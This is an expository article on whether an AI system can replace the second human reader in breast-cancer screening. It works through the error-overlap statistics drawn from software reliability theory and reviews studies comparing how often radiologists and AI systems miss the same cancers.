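# Whether the second reader in AI-assisted diagnosis must be human

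## How two-reader diagnosis works and what is in dispute

Double reading is a practice in diagnostic medicine in which two readers judge the same examination before anyone decides what should happen to the patient. It is best known in breast screening, where programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every two or three years. Screening finds cancer in fewer than one in a hundred of them, so a reader searches long runs of normal images for something rare and often faint, and misses some of it. A second reader catches part of what the first one missed, but this doubles the reading work, and experienced readers are scarce. Several companies now sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems that score mammograms for signs of cancer, and some screening services have begun to try them in place of the second reader. Whether this substitution is justified depends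 on why a second reading helps, and there are at least three different explanations.

### One mammogram, from first reading to follow-up

A woman attending an English breast screening unit might be 59, the average age of the 1,119,191 women whose records Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021). A radiographer takes two views of each breast. The first reader, who may be a radiologist, a breast clinician or a radiographer with advanced training, compares the images with her earlier mammograms if the service holds them. The reader then enters a decision, either returning her to routine screening or proposing to recall her for further tests.

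A second reader then judges the same images. The NHS guidance *Breast screening* (2024) makes this second reading mandatory and sets an expected minimum of 5,000 cases a year for each reader, but it leaves open whether the second reader may know the first reader's decision. In blinded reading, the software replaces the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered", though the second reader may still learn it from the paperwork. Blinding seems to matter mostly when the first reader wants to recall the woman. For women at their first screen, Cooper and colleagues estimated that an unblinded second reader agreed with a decision to recall 74.7 per cent of the time and a blinded one 69.8 per cent. Blinding made almost no difference when the first reader had cleared the woman. Whether second readers were blinded depended largely on local practice, so differences between centres may account for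 some of the gap.

If the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a panel, depending on the centre, decides whether to recall the woman. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall, to keep recalls down. If both readers clear the woman, she normally gets a letter saying that all is well, and no one reviews the images again. *Breast screening* notes that an arbitrator can reduce unnecessary recalls but cannot raise the sensitivity of the reading, because a cancer that neither reader flagged never reaches the arbitrator.

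A woman whom the programme recalls goes to an assessment clinic for more tests and, if the results look suspicious, a biopsy. For women who are not recalled, the only way to check the result is to wait and see whether cancer is diagnosed later. A cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one is called an interval cancer. In England, where women are screened every three years, an interval cancer can take up to three years to be diagnosed.

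The counts give a sense of proportion. Second readers worked blind for 382,490 of the women in the English records. The published disagreement rates imply that both readers wanted to recall about 11,900 of these women, that exactly one reader wanted to recall another 13,700, and that both readers cleared the remaining 93 per cent. After arbitration the programme recalled 15,149. With three years of follow-up, the outcomes were these:

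| | Cancer | No cancer recorded | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recalled | 3,399 | 11,750 | 15,149 |
| Not recalled | 724 | 366,617 | 367,341 |
| Total | 4,123 | 378,367 | 382,490 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom the process flags, here 3,399 out of 4,123, or 82.4 per cent. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, here 366,617 out of 378,367, or 96.9 per cent. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recalled people who have the disease, here 3,399 out of 15,149, or 22.4 per cent. Although specificity was high, more than three in four recalled women did not have cancer, because healthy women far outnumber those with cancer.

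These figures are less reliable than they look. Cooper and colleagues counted women without follow-up data as free of cancer, which probably overstates the sensitivity. They also counted 44 women as correctly recalled because they developed cancer within three years, even though the clinic had found nothing. The 724 cancers in the lower row include joint misses, which both readers cleared, and cases where one reader was suspicious but was overruled at arbitration. Some of the tumours may not have been visible on the day of screening. The table does not separate these groups, so it does not show how many were joint misses, the cases most relevant to the argument about AI.

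### Where the practice came from and what it adds

The idea of a second reading came out of an attempt to compare X-ray equipment. After the Second World War, the US Veterans Administration wanted to know which type of chest X-ray detected tuberculosis best, and had five readers evaluate hundreds of images. Lysen (2023) recounts in *Errors and fallibility in radiology* that the results, published in 1947, showed no type of image to be best but revealed striking disagreement among the readers. That study and a 1949 follow-up by the radiologist Henry Garland found that readers differed from one another in about 30 per cent of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20 per cent. The investigators recommended that at least two people read every film in mass surveys. Few services took the advice, partly because of doubts about feasibility and partly, on Lysen's account, because it touched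 on radiologists' professional standing.

Double reading has been standard in Scottish breast screening since the service began in 1990, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, and it later spread through the United Kingdom. Two readers with a third to settle disagreements is now the European standard, while a single reader is the norm in the United States, as *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes. In Canada, according to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*, the available resources do not allow a second reading of every mammogram, and the realistic option is a second reading only of cases already heading for recall. This can spare women unnecessary tests, but it cannot find cancers that the first reader missed.

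The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled studies comparing double reading, with consensus or arbitration, against single reading. Per 100,000 mammograms, double reading found 37 more cancers and resulted in 48 fewer interval cancers. It also led to 482 more recalls, though chance could explain that increase. The studies behind the accuracy estimates used film, which digital images have since replaced in most European programmes. The Commission still recommends double reading, conditionally and with moderate certainty.

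Newer digital data also show that a second reader increases detection, but the effect on recalls varies. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) found that in the southern Netherlands a second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens and recalls from 3.0 to 3.6 per cent. In an English study of 805,206 women, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that the first reader alone would have recalled 4.76 per cent (reported by Diagnostic Imaging), compared with 4.08 per cent after arbitration (reported by Radiology Business). If every suspicion led to a recall, adding a second reader could only increase recalls, so arbitration must have caused the English fall. Double reading therefore has two benefits, extra cancers found by the second reader and fewer false alarms after arbitration, and replacing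 the second reader need not affect both equally.

The benefit of finding the extra cancers that a second reader catches is also not quite settled. In the English study, the second reader alone found more than 8 per cent of the detected cancers, and these tended to be smaller and of lower grade. Some will have been dangerous tumours caught early, but others may never have caused the woman any trouble.

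Outside screening the evidence is patchier. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review*, reviewed 46 studies that did not deal solely with mammography or other screening, and found discrepancy rates from 0.4 to 22 per cent. The rate depended heavily on the setting. The lowest came from a study in which specialists in brain imaging reread 1,081 emergency head scans and found four clinically significant errors. Specialists at a children's hospital reported the highest, having major disagreements with 22 per cent of the original reports when they reread 773 cases referred from other institutions. A discrepancy is only a difference of opinion, and the second opinion can be the wrong one. Geijer and Geijer judged the rates rather low overall, and thought the labour better spent on high-risk types of examination and on rereading by sub-specialists.

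One study in their review compared different ways for two readers to work together. On chest X-rays of possible lung cancer, a single reader had a sensitivity of 33 per cent, two readers discussing the image together had 37 per cent, and two readers working separately had 46 per cent. Separate reading lowered specificity from 92 to 87 per cent, while joint reading left it at 92. The study had only 100 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a second reader helps less in finding disease when the two read together than when they read separately.

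### Where an AI system can enter

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies with about a million screens in total. Its classification shows that "AI-assisted screening" can mean many different things.

In reader replacement, an AI system takes the place of one of the two human readers. The system scores each examination, and a score above a fixed threshold counts as a vote to recall. In the most common version, a human arbitrator settles disagreements between the system and the remaining reader. Another version has no arbitrator and recalls every woman whom either of them flags. A lower threshold finds more cancers but raises more false alarms, so whoever sets it decides how strict the AI reader is. In one Swedish simulation, researchers set the threshold so that the system would send as many cases to consensus discussion as two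 human readers had.

In AI triage, the score determines how many humans read a case. Some designs clear the lowest-scoring examinations without any human reading, and some also recall the highest-scoring ones automatically. In the more cautious Swedish trial MASAI, at least one radiologist read every woman's images, and two read those in the top score band.

The system can also have no vote and only mark suspicious areas on the image during the ordinary reading, leaving the radiologist to decide what to make of them. Or it can be a third reader alongside two humans, as in one arm of the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, where a case that any of the three flagged could go to the usual consensus discussion. This last design still requires both human readings. It can show whether a machine finds cancers that two humans miss, but not whether the second human was needed.

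Only reader replacement puts that question directly, and even there the usual version keeps a human in reserve as arbitrator.

### Three explanations of the benefit

The simplest explanation is redundancy. People tire, blink and get interrupted, and any competent second look catches the resulting slips, whoever takes it. An old finding that radiologists contradict their own earlier readings in a fifth of cases gives this idea some support, since it suggests that even the same reader would catch something on another day. Solveig Hofvind and Christoph Lee came close to this view in an editorial on screening in the United States, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*, when they wrote that "those extra sets of eyes may not necessarily need to be human". If redundancy is the right explanation, replacing a human reader with an AI system of about the same accuracy,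 at a similar threshold, should leave detection and interval cancers about the same, and the system could be chosen on accuracy alone.

That last step does not hold under the difference explanation. On this view, misses are only partly slips, because some tumours are hard to see for nearly everyone with the same training. A second reader who finds the same tumours hard to see adds little, however good that reader's overall record. The pair protects patients through low error overlap, meaning that the two readers seldom err on the same cases. The effect of replacing one radiologist with an AI system would then depend on whether the system misses the same cancers as the remaining human. A system somewhat less accurate than a radiologist might make a better partner, and a more accurate one might make a worse partner. Testing the system by itself would therefore be a poor guide to how well the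 pair detects cancer.

On the human judgement explanation, a clinician contributes something that a machine cannot. This may be the ability to weigh symptoms that a woman mentioned at her appointment, which English readers have to do and which may not show in the image. It could also be what readers learn about the results of their own decisions by taking part in assessment clinics and reviews of interval cancers. It cannot be a medical degree, at least in England, because *Breast screening* allows two radiographers to read a case between them. If the explanation holds, replacing a reader should do some harm even when the system is as accurate as the reader it replaces and its errors differ usefully from those of the remaining reader. The harm might appear as missed cancers where the context mattered, or as faults that a second clinician would have noticed.

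Some older evidence counts against the strongest form of the human judgement view. In a small study of lung nodules on chest scans, also in the review by Geijer and Geijer, one radiologist had a sensitivity of 54 per cent, two radiologists 67 per cent, and one radiologist with detection software 79 per cent. The software raised more false alarms, and the 457 nodules came from only nine patients. Still, the software helped a radiologist find more nodules than a second radiologist did. It may have helped through redundancy, by adding a second look, or through difference, by examining the scans in another way. Total detection rates will seldom separate the two, which requires records of the cases each reader missed.

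A British trial now under way, EDITH, will supply much of the missing data. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives its size as nearly 700,000 women over three years. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial randomly assigns each clinic day to one of three arms: two human readers, one human reader followed by an AI system, or AI triage. It will compare cancer detection and recall first, and interval cancers only after more than three years of follow-up. Human arbitrators settle disagreements in every arm, so EDITH cannot show what would happen without them. The registration also specifies that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. That is possible when a case goes to arbitration, but it is hard to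 see how it could apply to a woman whom the one human reader and the AI system both clear, since there is no disagreement to arbitrate and only one person has looked at her images. Under double reading by humans, about 93 in every 100 women are cleared by both readers, including any whose cancer both readers missed.

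## Why a second reading catches missed disease

The number of cancers that both readers miss depends on each reader's miss rate (one minus sensitivity) and on how often they miss the same cancers. Published accuracy figures usually leave out this overlap. Most of the theory comes from engineers who faced the same problem in the 1980s when building safety systems from two or more computer programs.

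### The joint miss rate

Consider only the screened women who have cancer. For each of them, let M₁ equal 1 if the first reader misses the cancer and 0 if not, and let M₂ record the same for the second reader. The average of M₁ over all these women is the first reader's miss rate, m₁, and the average of M₂ is the second reader's, m₂. The product M₁M₂ equals 1 only when both readers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which gives

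joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + Cov(M₁, M₂)

The equation holds for any kind of reader. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) use it in *Modelling software design diversity* for two safety programs, either of which can shut down an industrial plant. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) apply it in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* to a person reading mammograms with a computer aid.

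Suppose that each reader misses 17 per cent of cancers. If their errors are independent, the covariance is zero and both readers miss 0.17 × 0.17, or 2.89 per cent, of cancers. If the second reader repeats every error of the first, both miss the same 17 per cent and the second reading finds no additional cancers. Running the same software twice on the same image normally has this result. The covariance can also be negative, and if the two readers never miss the same cancer, the joint miss rate is zero.

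Estimating the covariance requires both readers' decisions on the same cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give an invented example with a clinician and a large language model, a program trained on text that can propose diagnoses. Of 1,000 cases, only the clinician errs in 80, only the model errs in 60, and both err in 15. The clinician's error rate is 9.5 per cent and the model's is 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would err in 0.71 per cent of cases. They both err in 1.5 per cent, which is 2.1 times as high, and this ratio is a convenient measure of error overlap.

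The ratio is hard to estimate precisely from small samples. Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital reject a model whose ratio exceeds 1.2. They calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass this test in only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000. In breast screening the relevant cases are the cancers, and collecting 1,000 of them takes more than 100,000 screens.

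### Why hard cases defeat both readers

Two people who never confer may still not err independently. Some software engineers assumed independence when they had separate teams write the same program and combined the versions' outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the mid-1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to one specification, and the researchers ran them all on a million test inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict.

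Knight and Leveson also calculated how reliable the programs would be if they voted in threes. According to Littlewood and colleagues, these trios were still about ten times as reliable as single programs on average, although some trios were worse than some single programs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programs written separately should fail together. Their argument carries over to diagnosis almost word for word, and Littlewood and colleagues themselves point out that it fits different people making mistakes on the same task. Let θ(x) be the probability that a reader picked at random from some population, say all qualified screen readers, misses case x. Now pick two readers independently. On any given case, one reader's miss has no influence on the other's, so both miss it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all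 cases gives

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average miss rate, and its square is the joint miss rate under independence. Var(θ) is the variance in difficulty between cases. Since a variance is never negative, two readers from the same population will on average both miss a case at least as often as they would if their misses were independent, and exactly as often only if every case is equally hard.

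Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, and the chance that both do is 0.26, the average of 0.16 and 0.36, rather than the 0.25 expected if the results were independent. The coins do not affect each other, but a tail on one makes the second condition more likely, and so makes a tail on the other more likely. Similarly, a miss by one reader is evidence that the case is hard. If θ is the chance that a reader misses a given case, one reader's miss raises the chance that the other also misses it from E[θ] to E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

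Even modest variation in difficulty between inputs can matter a great deal. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, a program fails on average on two in 10,000 inputs, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs people might write to fail. If programs failed independently, five of them voting by majority would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. With the assumed variation in difficulty, it would take seventeen programs to achieve a failure rate that low.

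Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80 per cent of cancers are easy to find and 20 per cent are hard, and that human readers miss 5 per cent of the easy ones and 65 per cent of the hard ones. Out of 1,000 cancers, one human misses 40 easy and 130 hard, or 170 in all. A second human misses 5 per cent of those 40 and 65 per cent of those 130, so both miss 2 easy and 84.5 hard cancers. The joint miss rate is 8.65 per cent, about three times the 2.89 per cent expected if their misses were independent. The difference, 5.76 percentage points, is the variance of θ.

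The second human finds 83 per cent of all cancers but only 49 per cent of those the first human missed, because most of the missed cancers are hard to detect. The redundancy explanation works best when cancers hardly vary in difficulty, so that a miss is a slip that could have happened on any image. The more difficulty varies, the less a second reader of the same kind can add.

### A partner who finds different cases hard

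Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the result to two different populations. For programs these could be teams using different methods, and for diagnosis they could be human readers and AI systems. Each population has its own difficulty function, θA and θB, and a pair with one reader from each jointly misses

E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

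A covariance now replaces the variance. It is small if the cases that are hard for one population are only slightly harder than average for the other. If those cases are easier than average for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than it would if the two failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues wonder whether negative covariance will ever matter in practice. The covariance was positive in the data from Knight and Leveson's programs, and the one negative example they mention came from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors.

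The second reader in the example could instead be an AI system that misses 15 per cent of the easy cancers and 25 per cent of the hard ones. It would also miss 17 per cent overall (0.8 × 15 plus 0.2 × 25), so a test of each reader alone would rate it equal to a human. But it would miss only 6 of the 40 easy cancers and 32.5 of the 130 hard ones that the first human missed. The joint miss rate would fall to 3.85 per cent, less than half that of two humans. The covariance would still be positive, at 0.96 percentage points, because hard cancers are somewhat harder for the AI system too.

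If the AI system misses a share e of the easy cancers and a share h of the hard ones, it and the first human reader together miss 0.04e + 0.13h of all cancers. The AI's miss rate on hard cancers matters more than three times as much as its miss rate on easy ones, even though hard cancers are only a fifth of the total, because the first reader misses so many of them.

| Second reader | Easy cancers missed | Hard cancers missed | Missed when reading alone | Missed jointly with a human |
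|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Another human | 5% | 65% | 17% | 8.65% |
| AI system as above | 15% | 25% | 17% | 3.85% |
| AI system worse on easy cancers | 30% | 25% | 29% | 4.45% |
| AI system more like a human | 10% | 45% | 17% | 6.25% |
| AI system better on easy cancers only | 0% | 70% | 14% | 9.10% |

The AI system that misses 29 per cent of cancers is much less accurate than a human but a much better second reader. If it missed every easy cancer and still missed only 25 per cent of the hard ones, the joint miss rate would be 7.25 per cent, which is still better than with a second human. Strigini and colleagues argued in 2003 that a computer aid for mammography that was especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful, even if it was much less good at most others. The last row shows the opposite case, a system that is more accurate than a human but a slightly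 worse second reader.

The AI system's advantage shrinks as its strengths and weaknesses come to resemble those of a human reader. If the system keeps missing 15 per cent of the easy cancers, the advantage is gone once it misses about 62 per cent of the hard ones. The advantage also disappears if humans miss easy and hard cancers equally often. If they missed 17 per cent of each, any partner with a 17 per cent miss rate would bring the joint rate to 2.89 per cent, provided errors were independent within each group, so a second human would do as well as a machine.

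That proviso applies to every figure in the table. Littlewood and colleagues expect it to fail for most pairs of programs, because inputs of the same type still differ in difficulty. The hard group, for example, might contain tumours that are barely visible to anyone. If the AI system's misses overlapped with the human's as much as possible within each group, the two would jointly miss 5 per cent of the easy cancers and 25 per cent of the hard ones, or 9 per cent overall, which is worse than the 8.65 per cent for two humans. The comparison is unfair to the AI system, since two humans' misses would presumably overlap within the groups too. Still, a system that does well on a broad category, such as small tumours, may not find the particular ones a human misses. Researchers have begun to measure directly whether it does.

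The formulas give no inherent advantage to a pair that includes a human. Two separately developed AI systems, each missing 15 per cent of the easy cancers and 25 per cent of the hard ones, would jointly miss 3.05 per cent if their errors were independent within each group, compared with 3.85 per cent for the mixed pair. Littlewood and Miller's model guarantees only that a mixed pair does at least as well as the average of the two unmixed pairs, here 5.85 per cent. This follows because (θA − θB)² is never negative, so E[θAθB] can be no larger than the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. The mixed pair can still miss more cancers than the better of the two unmixed pairs. However, two AI systems may not err that independently, since their developers may have used similar data and methods.

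These are also averages over populations of readers, while a screening service buys one particular AI system. The general equation still holds for that system and a particular radiologist, but the result may be well above or below the average, just as some of Knight and Leveson's trios did worse than some single programs.

### False alarms and the rule for combining two opinions

So far a flag from either reader has counted as finding the cancer. Under that rule, healthy women whom either reader flags also come back for tests. Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of healthy women whom each reader wrongly flags, and f₁₂ the share whom both flag. As with misses, f₁₂ equals f₁f₂ plus a covariance. If the programme recalls every woman whom either reader flags, the false alarm rate is f₁ + f₂ − f₁₂. If it recalls only women whom both flag, the rate is f₁₂. The formulas are reversed for missed cancers.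 Recalling women on either flag misses only the cancers that both readers miss, while requiring both flags misses every cancer that at least one reader misses, a rate of m₁ + m₂ minus the joint miss rate.

When a flag from either reader is enough for recall, it therefore helps if the readers miss different cancers and raise the same false alarms. The opposite pattern, shared misses and different false alarms, helps when recall requires both flags.

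To continue the example, suppose that each reader flags 4 per cent of healthy women. Suppose also that two human readers flag 1.5 per cent of healthy women in common, and that a human and the AI system flag 0.4 per cent in common.

| Pair and rule | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two humans, either flag | 8.65% | 6.5% |
| Human and AI system, either flag | 3.85% | 7.6% |
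| Two humans, both flags | 25.35% | 1.5% |
| Human and AI system, both flags | 30.15% | 0.4% |

The AI system is a better second reader than a human when either reader's flag is enough for a recall, but using it misses more cancers when both readers must flag a case. Its advantage under the first rule also looks smaller once false alarms are counted. If eight in every 1,000 women have cancer, replacing the second human with the AI under that rule would find about 0.4 more cancers per 1,000 women screened and recall about 11 more healthy women. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how one weighs finding a cancer earlier against recalling a healthy woman, and the formulas don't include that weighting.

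Human readers seem to share many of their false alarms. In the English records described earlier, at most 4,123 of the 11,900 or so women whom both readers wanted to recall had a recorded cancer, so the two readers agreed on more than 7,700 false alarms. Each reader flagged about 5 per cent of women on average, and if their false alarms had been independent, they would have agreed on fewer than 1,000. Scar tissue or a harmless lump may look suspicious to almost anyone with the same training. A second human would mostly repeat the first reader's false alarms, while an AI system that flags different features would add new ones, even if it flagged no more women in total.

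*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this result, using scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. In one of its datasets, 390 images from Emory University in Atlanta, radiologists had a sensitivity of 76.3 per cent and a specificity of 76.8 per cent. At one threshold, the AI system had a sensitivity of 72.3 per cent and a specificity of 70 per cent. Requiring both to flag an image lowered sensitivity to 62.2 per cent and raised specificity to 93.4 per cent. If the two had detected cancers independently, sensitivity would have been only 55 per cent, so they tended to find the same cancers. The same figures imply that recalling patients flagged by either one would have given a sensitivity of about 86 per cent and a specificity of about 53 per cent. All of this assumes that the AI system would not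 make radiologists stricter or more lenient, an assumption that Mastrianni and colleagues consider unlikely to hold.

In all three mammography datasets, radiologists' and AI systems' scores were more strongly correlated on cancers (0.40 to 0.67) than on healthy women (0.07 to 0.29). This pattern favours recalling a woman only when both the radiologist and the AI flag her, rather than when either does. However, the correlations are rough because two of the datasets recorded radiologists' opinions only as coarse categories or a yes or no.

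Most European programmes send disagreements between the two readers to arbitration. If the arbitrator were always right, the pair would miss a cancer only when both readers missed it, and recall a healthy woman only when both flagged her. Readers whose errors rarely overlapped would then make fewer errors of both kinds as a pair. The more mistakes real arbitrators make, the less a pair gains from having different errors.

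### Pooling opinions of unequal quality

Another way to combine opinions is to collect several independent judgements and let the group decide, for example by majority vote. This often makes doctors' diagnoses more accurate. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (2019), Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues merged the separate diagnoses of physicians and medical students on structured online cases into weighted lists. Groups as small as two were more accurate than individual physicians, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of non-specialists were even more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' field.

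A group's combined diagnosis is less likely to beat its best doctor than a typical one. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues examined more than 20,000 diagnoses from earlier studies of breast and skin cancer and found that groups outperformed their best member only when the members were similarly accurate. When accuracy differed too much, combining the decisions gave worse results than relying on the best diagnostician. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a 2018 study of X-rays and magnetic resonance images of the lower spine, found the same pattern. Groups in that study did better than the average reader, so pooling was the sensible choice when nobody knew who the best reader was.

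A vote among three readers shows why similar accuracy matters. If each errs in 10 per cent of cases, independently of the others, the majority is wrong in 2.8 per cent. If one errs in 10 per cent and the other two in 30 per cent, the majority is wrong in 13.2 per cent. The vote is still much more accurate than the average reader, but less accurate than the best reader alone, because the two weaker readers sometimes outvote the stronger one.

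This is consistent with the earlier example, in which an AI system that missed 29 per cent of cancers was a better partner than a human who missed 17 per cent, because that comparison counted only misses. When patients are recalled if either reader flags them, neither reader can cancel the other's correct flag. A weak second reader can then reduce misses but not add to them, so the harm it does is in false alarms. In a majority vote, or when an arbitrator gives both opinions equal weight, a weak reader can also make the pair miss a cancer that the stronger reader found.

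Adding voters can also make a majority vote less accurate when most readers miss the same cases. In the worked example, 65 per cent of humans miss any given hard cancer. Three humans voting by majority would miss 14.9 per cent of all cancers, slightly fewer than the 17 per cent that one human misses. With enough voters, however, the majority would miss every hard cancer, and the miss rate would rise towards 20 per cent. Eckhardt and Lee found the same reversal in software, where adding versions of a program at first improved reliability and then made it worse than that of a single version.

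Pooling can also make outcomes depend less on which reader a patient gets. *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2021) found that combining decisions reduced differences in how accurate experts were and in how readily they said yes, in fields including breast and skin cancer diagnosis. This can be useful to a service with some strict and some lenient readers, even if average accuracy barely changes.

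*Diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where Kurvers works, recommends accuracy as a key criterion for forming diagnostic groups and gives double reading of mammograms as an example. When one of the two readers is an AI system, the human may be the less accurate one. Mastrianni and colleagues modelled this with Dutch mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and a radiologist of middling accuracy among the twelve who read them. They let the AI system clear the lowest-scoring women, recall the highest-scoring ones, or do both, and left the remaining decisions to the radiologist. Every combination did better than the radiologist alone and worse than the AI system alone.

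## How often humans and AI systems miss the same cases

Few studies count the diseased cases that both readers in a pair miss. Many report only overall agreement, which mostly reflects agreement on healthy cases. There is some direct evidence on pairs of clinicians and on clinicians paired with AI systems, but very little on one clinician reading the same cases twice or on pairs of AI systems.

### One clinician reading twice

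If most misses were slips, radiologists would often catch them when they read the same mammogram again months later. In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 102 radiologists who rated up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The median radiologist changed the diagnosis in 21 per cent of cases. In a second dataset, 13 physicians read 300 images of the lower spine twice and typically changed 13 per cent of their diagnoses.

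The more the experts disagreed about a case, the more likely each of them was to judge it differently the second time. Litvinova and colleagues had predicted this from a simple model in which an expert samples several cues from a case and follows the majority of them. If a share P of experts judges a case correctly, and the experts are all alike, the chance that one expert gives two different answers is 2P(1 − P). This is 50 per cent when the experts split evenly, 18 per cent when nine in ten agree, and zero when they all agree. The formula gives the same result whether the majority is right or wrong, so a radiologist who mistakes a cancer for harmless tissue will almost always do so again if almost every other radiologist makes the same mistake. A repeat reading can therefore correct errors on ambiguous images, but few of the errors on images that mislead nearly everyone.

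Radiologists differ from one another, but this model treats experts as interchangeable, so a second reading by the same person helps as much as a reading by a colleague. In *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management* (Howard, 1994), ten radiologists interpreted 150 mammograms twice, five months apart, and were more consistent with themselves than with each other. Their sensitivity ranged from 37 to 85 per cent. A colleague's reading therefore probably adds more than a repeat reading. It is unclear how much more, because these studies counted changed diagnoses, including correct ones that became wrong, and a rate of repeated misses can't be calculated from those counts.

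### Two clinicians

English breast screening provides good counts of how often pairs of clinicians miss the same cancers. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, examined 401,682 women screened between 2012 and 2014 whose two readers worked blind. Among women at their first screen, 1,279 had a cancer that was found at that screen, at the next one, or in between. The first reader cleared 541 of these women, the second cleared 512, and both cleared 461. If the two readers had erred independently, both would have cleared about 217. The second reader missed 40 per cent of all the cancers but 85 per cent of those the first reader had missed.

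These miss rates are far higher than the ones usually quoted for screening, mainly because Quinn and colleagues included cancers found at the next screen, normally three years later. Many of the 387 such cancers in this group were probably invisible, or not yet there, at the first screen. Leaving all 387 out would reduce the joint misses from 461 to somewhere between 74 and 172, assuming that at least one reader had flagged every cancer the programme found at the first screen. But the ratio of observed to expected joint misses would rise from 2.1 to at least 2.7, because cancers that nobody could have seen raise both readers' miss rates, and two readers who each miss 40 per cent of cancers will often miss the same ones by chance. The ratio can never exceed one divided by the higher of the two miss rates, so a low ratio may simply mean that both readers missed many cancers.

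Overlap also depends on who the two readers are. Among the 81 reader pairs in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, an agreement score averaged 0.58 but ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. Some pairs had read little more than a hundred cases together, so chance accounts for part of that range. Still, the average may not describe most pairs of human readers well.

### A radiologist and an AI system

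*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* gives the same kind of count for a radiologist and an AI system. It covers 454 cancers in South Korean women who had already had cancer in the other breast. On the mammograms, the radiologists and the AI system both detected 205 of the cancers and both missed 145. The AI system alone found 66, and the radiologists alone found 38. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 85 cancers, so the actual number was 1.7 times as high. The AI system missed 40 per cent of all the cancers and 69 per cent of those that the radiologists missed.

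The English second readers also missed 40 per cent overall, but they missed 85 per cent of the cancers that the first reader had missed. This is only weak evidence that an AI system is a better second reader than a human, because the missed cancers were identified differently. Many of the South Korean cancers that radiologists missed on mammography were found by ultrasound or other imaging, whereas the English count includes cancers that surfaced years later. Both groups include tumours that no reader could have found on the mammogram, probably in different proportions. A fair comparison would need two humans and an AI system to read the same images.

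In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (2024), Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues at the University of Sydney studied 729 cancers found by Australia's screening programme in women whose previous mammogram two radiologists had reported as normal. Two experienced radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements, reviewed the earlier images and classed 188 of the cancers, about a quarter, as missed, meaning that the tumour had been visible and warranted action. The team then tested two publicly available AI models, GMIC and GLAM, after further training on images from the same programme. GMIC detected 156 of the missed cancers (83 per cent) and GLAM detected 150 (80 per cent). Both did better on the remaining cancers, detecting 90 and 87 per cent respectively.

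Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding GMIC to two radiologists could find more than 82 per cent of the cancers that would otherwise be overlooked. This holds only if the model read the earlier images, on which the radiologists had missed the cancers. The paper is unclear on this, and one of its results suggests otherwise. GMIC also detected about 89 per cent of the cancers that the reviewing radiologists could not see on the earlier images even when they knew where to look. A model is unlikely to do so well on images with no visible tumour, so it probably read the later mammograms, on which the programme had already found the cancers. If so, the study shows that tumours radiologists had overlooked were still somewhat harder than average for AI models to detect at a later stage, but not how many of them the models would have caught in time.

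In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) searched 1,829 examinations from six European centres for cancers that either a commercial AI system or human readers had detected and the other had missed. In earlier studies, 39 radiologists had read the examinations. Of the 26 cancers left after exclusions, the AI system had missed 15 and human readers 11. The cancers missed by the AI system were smaller, with a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those missed by humans.

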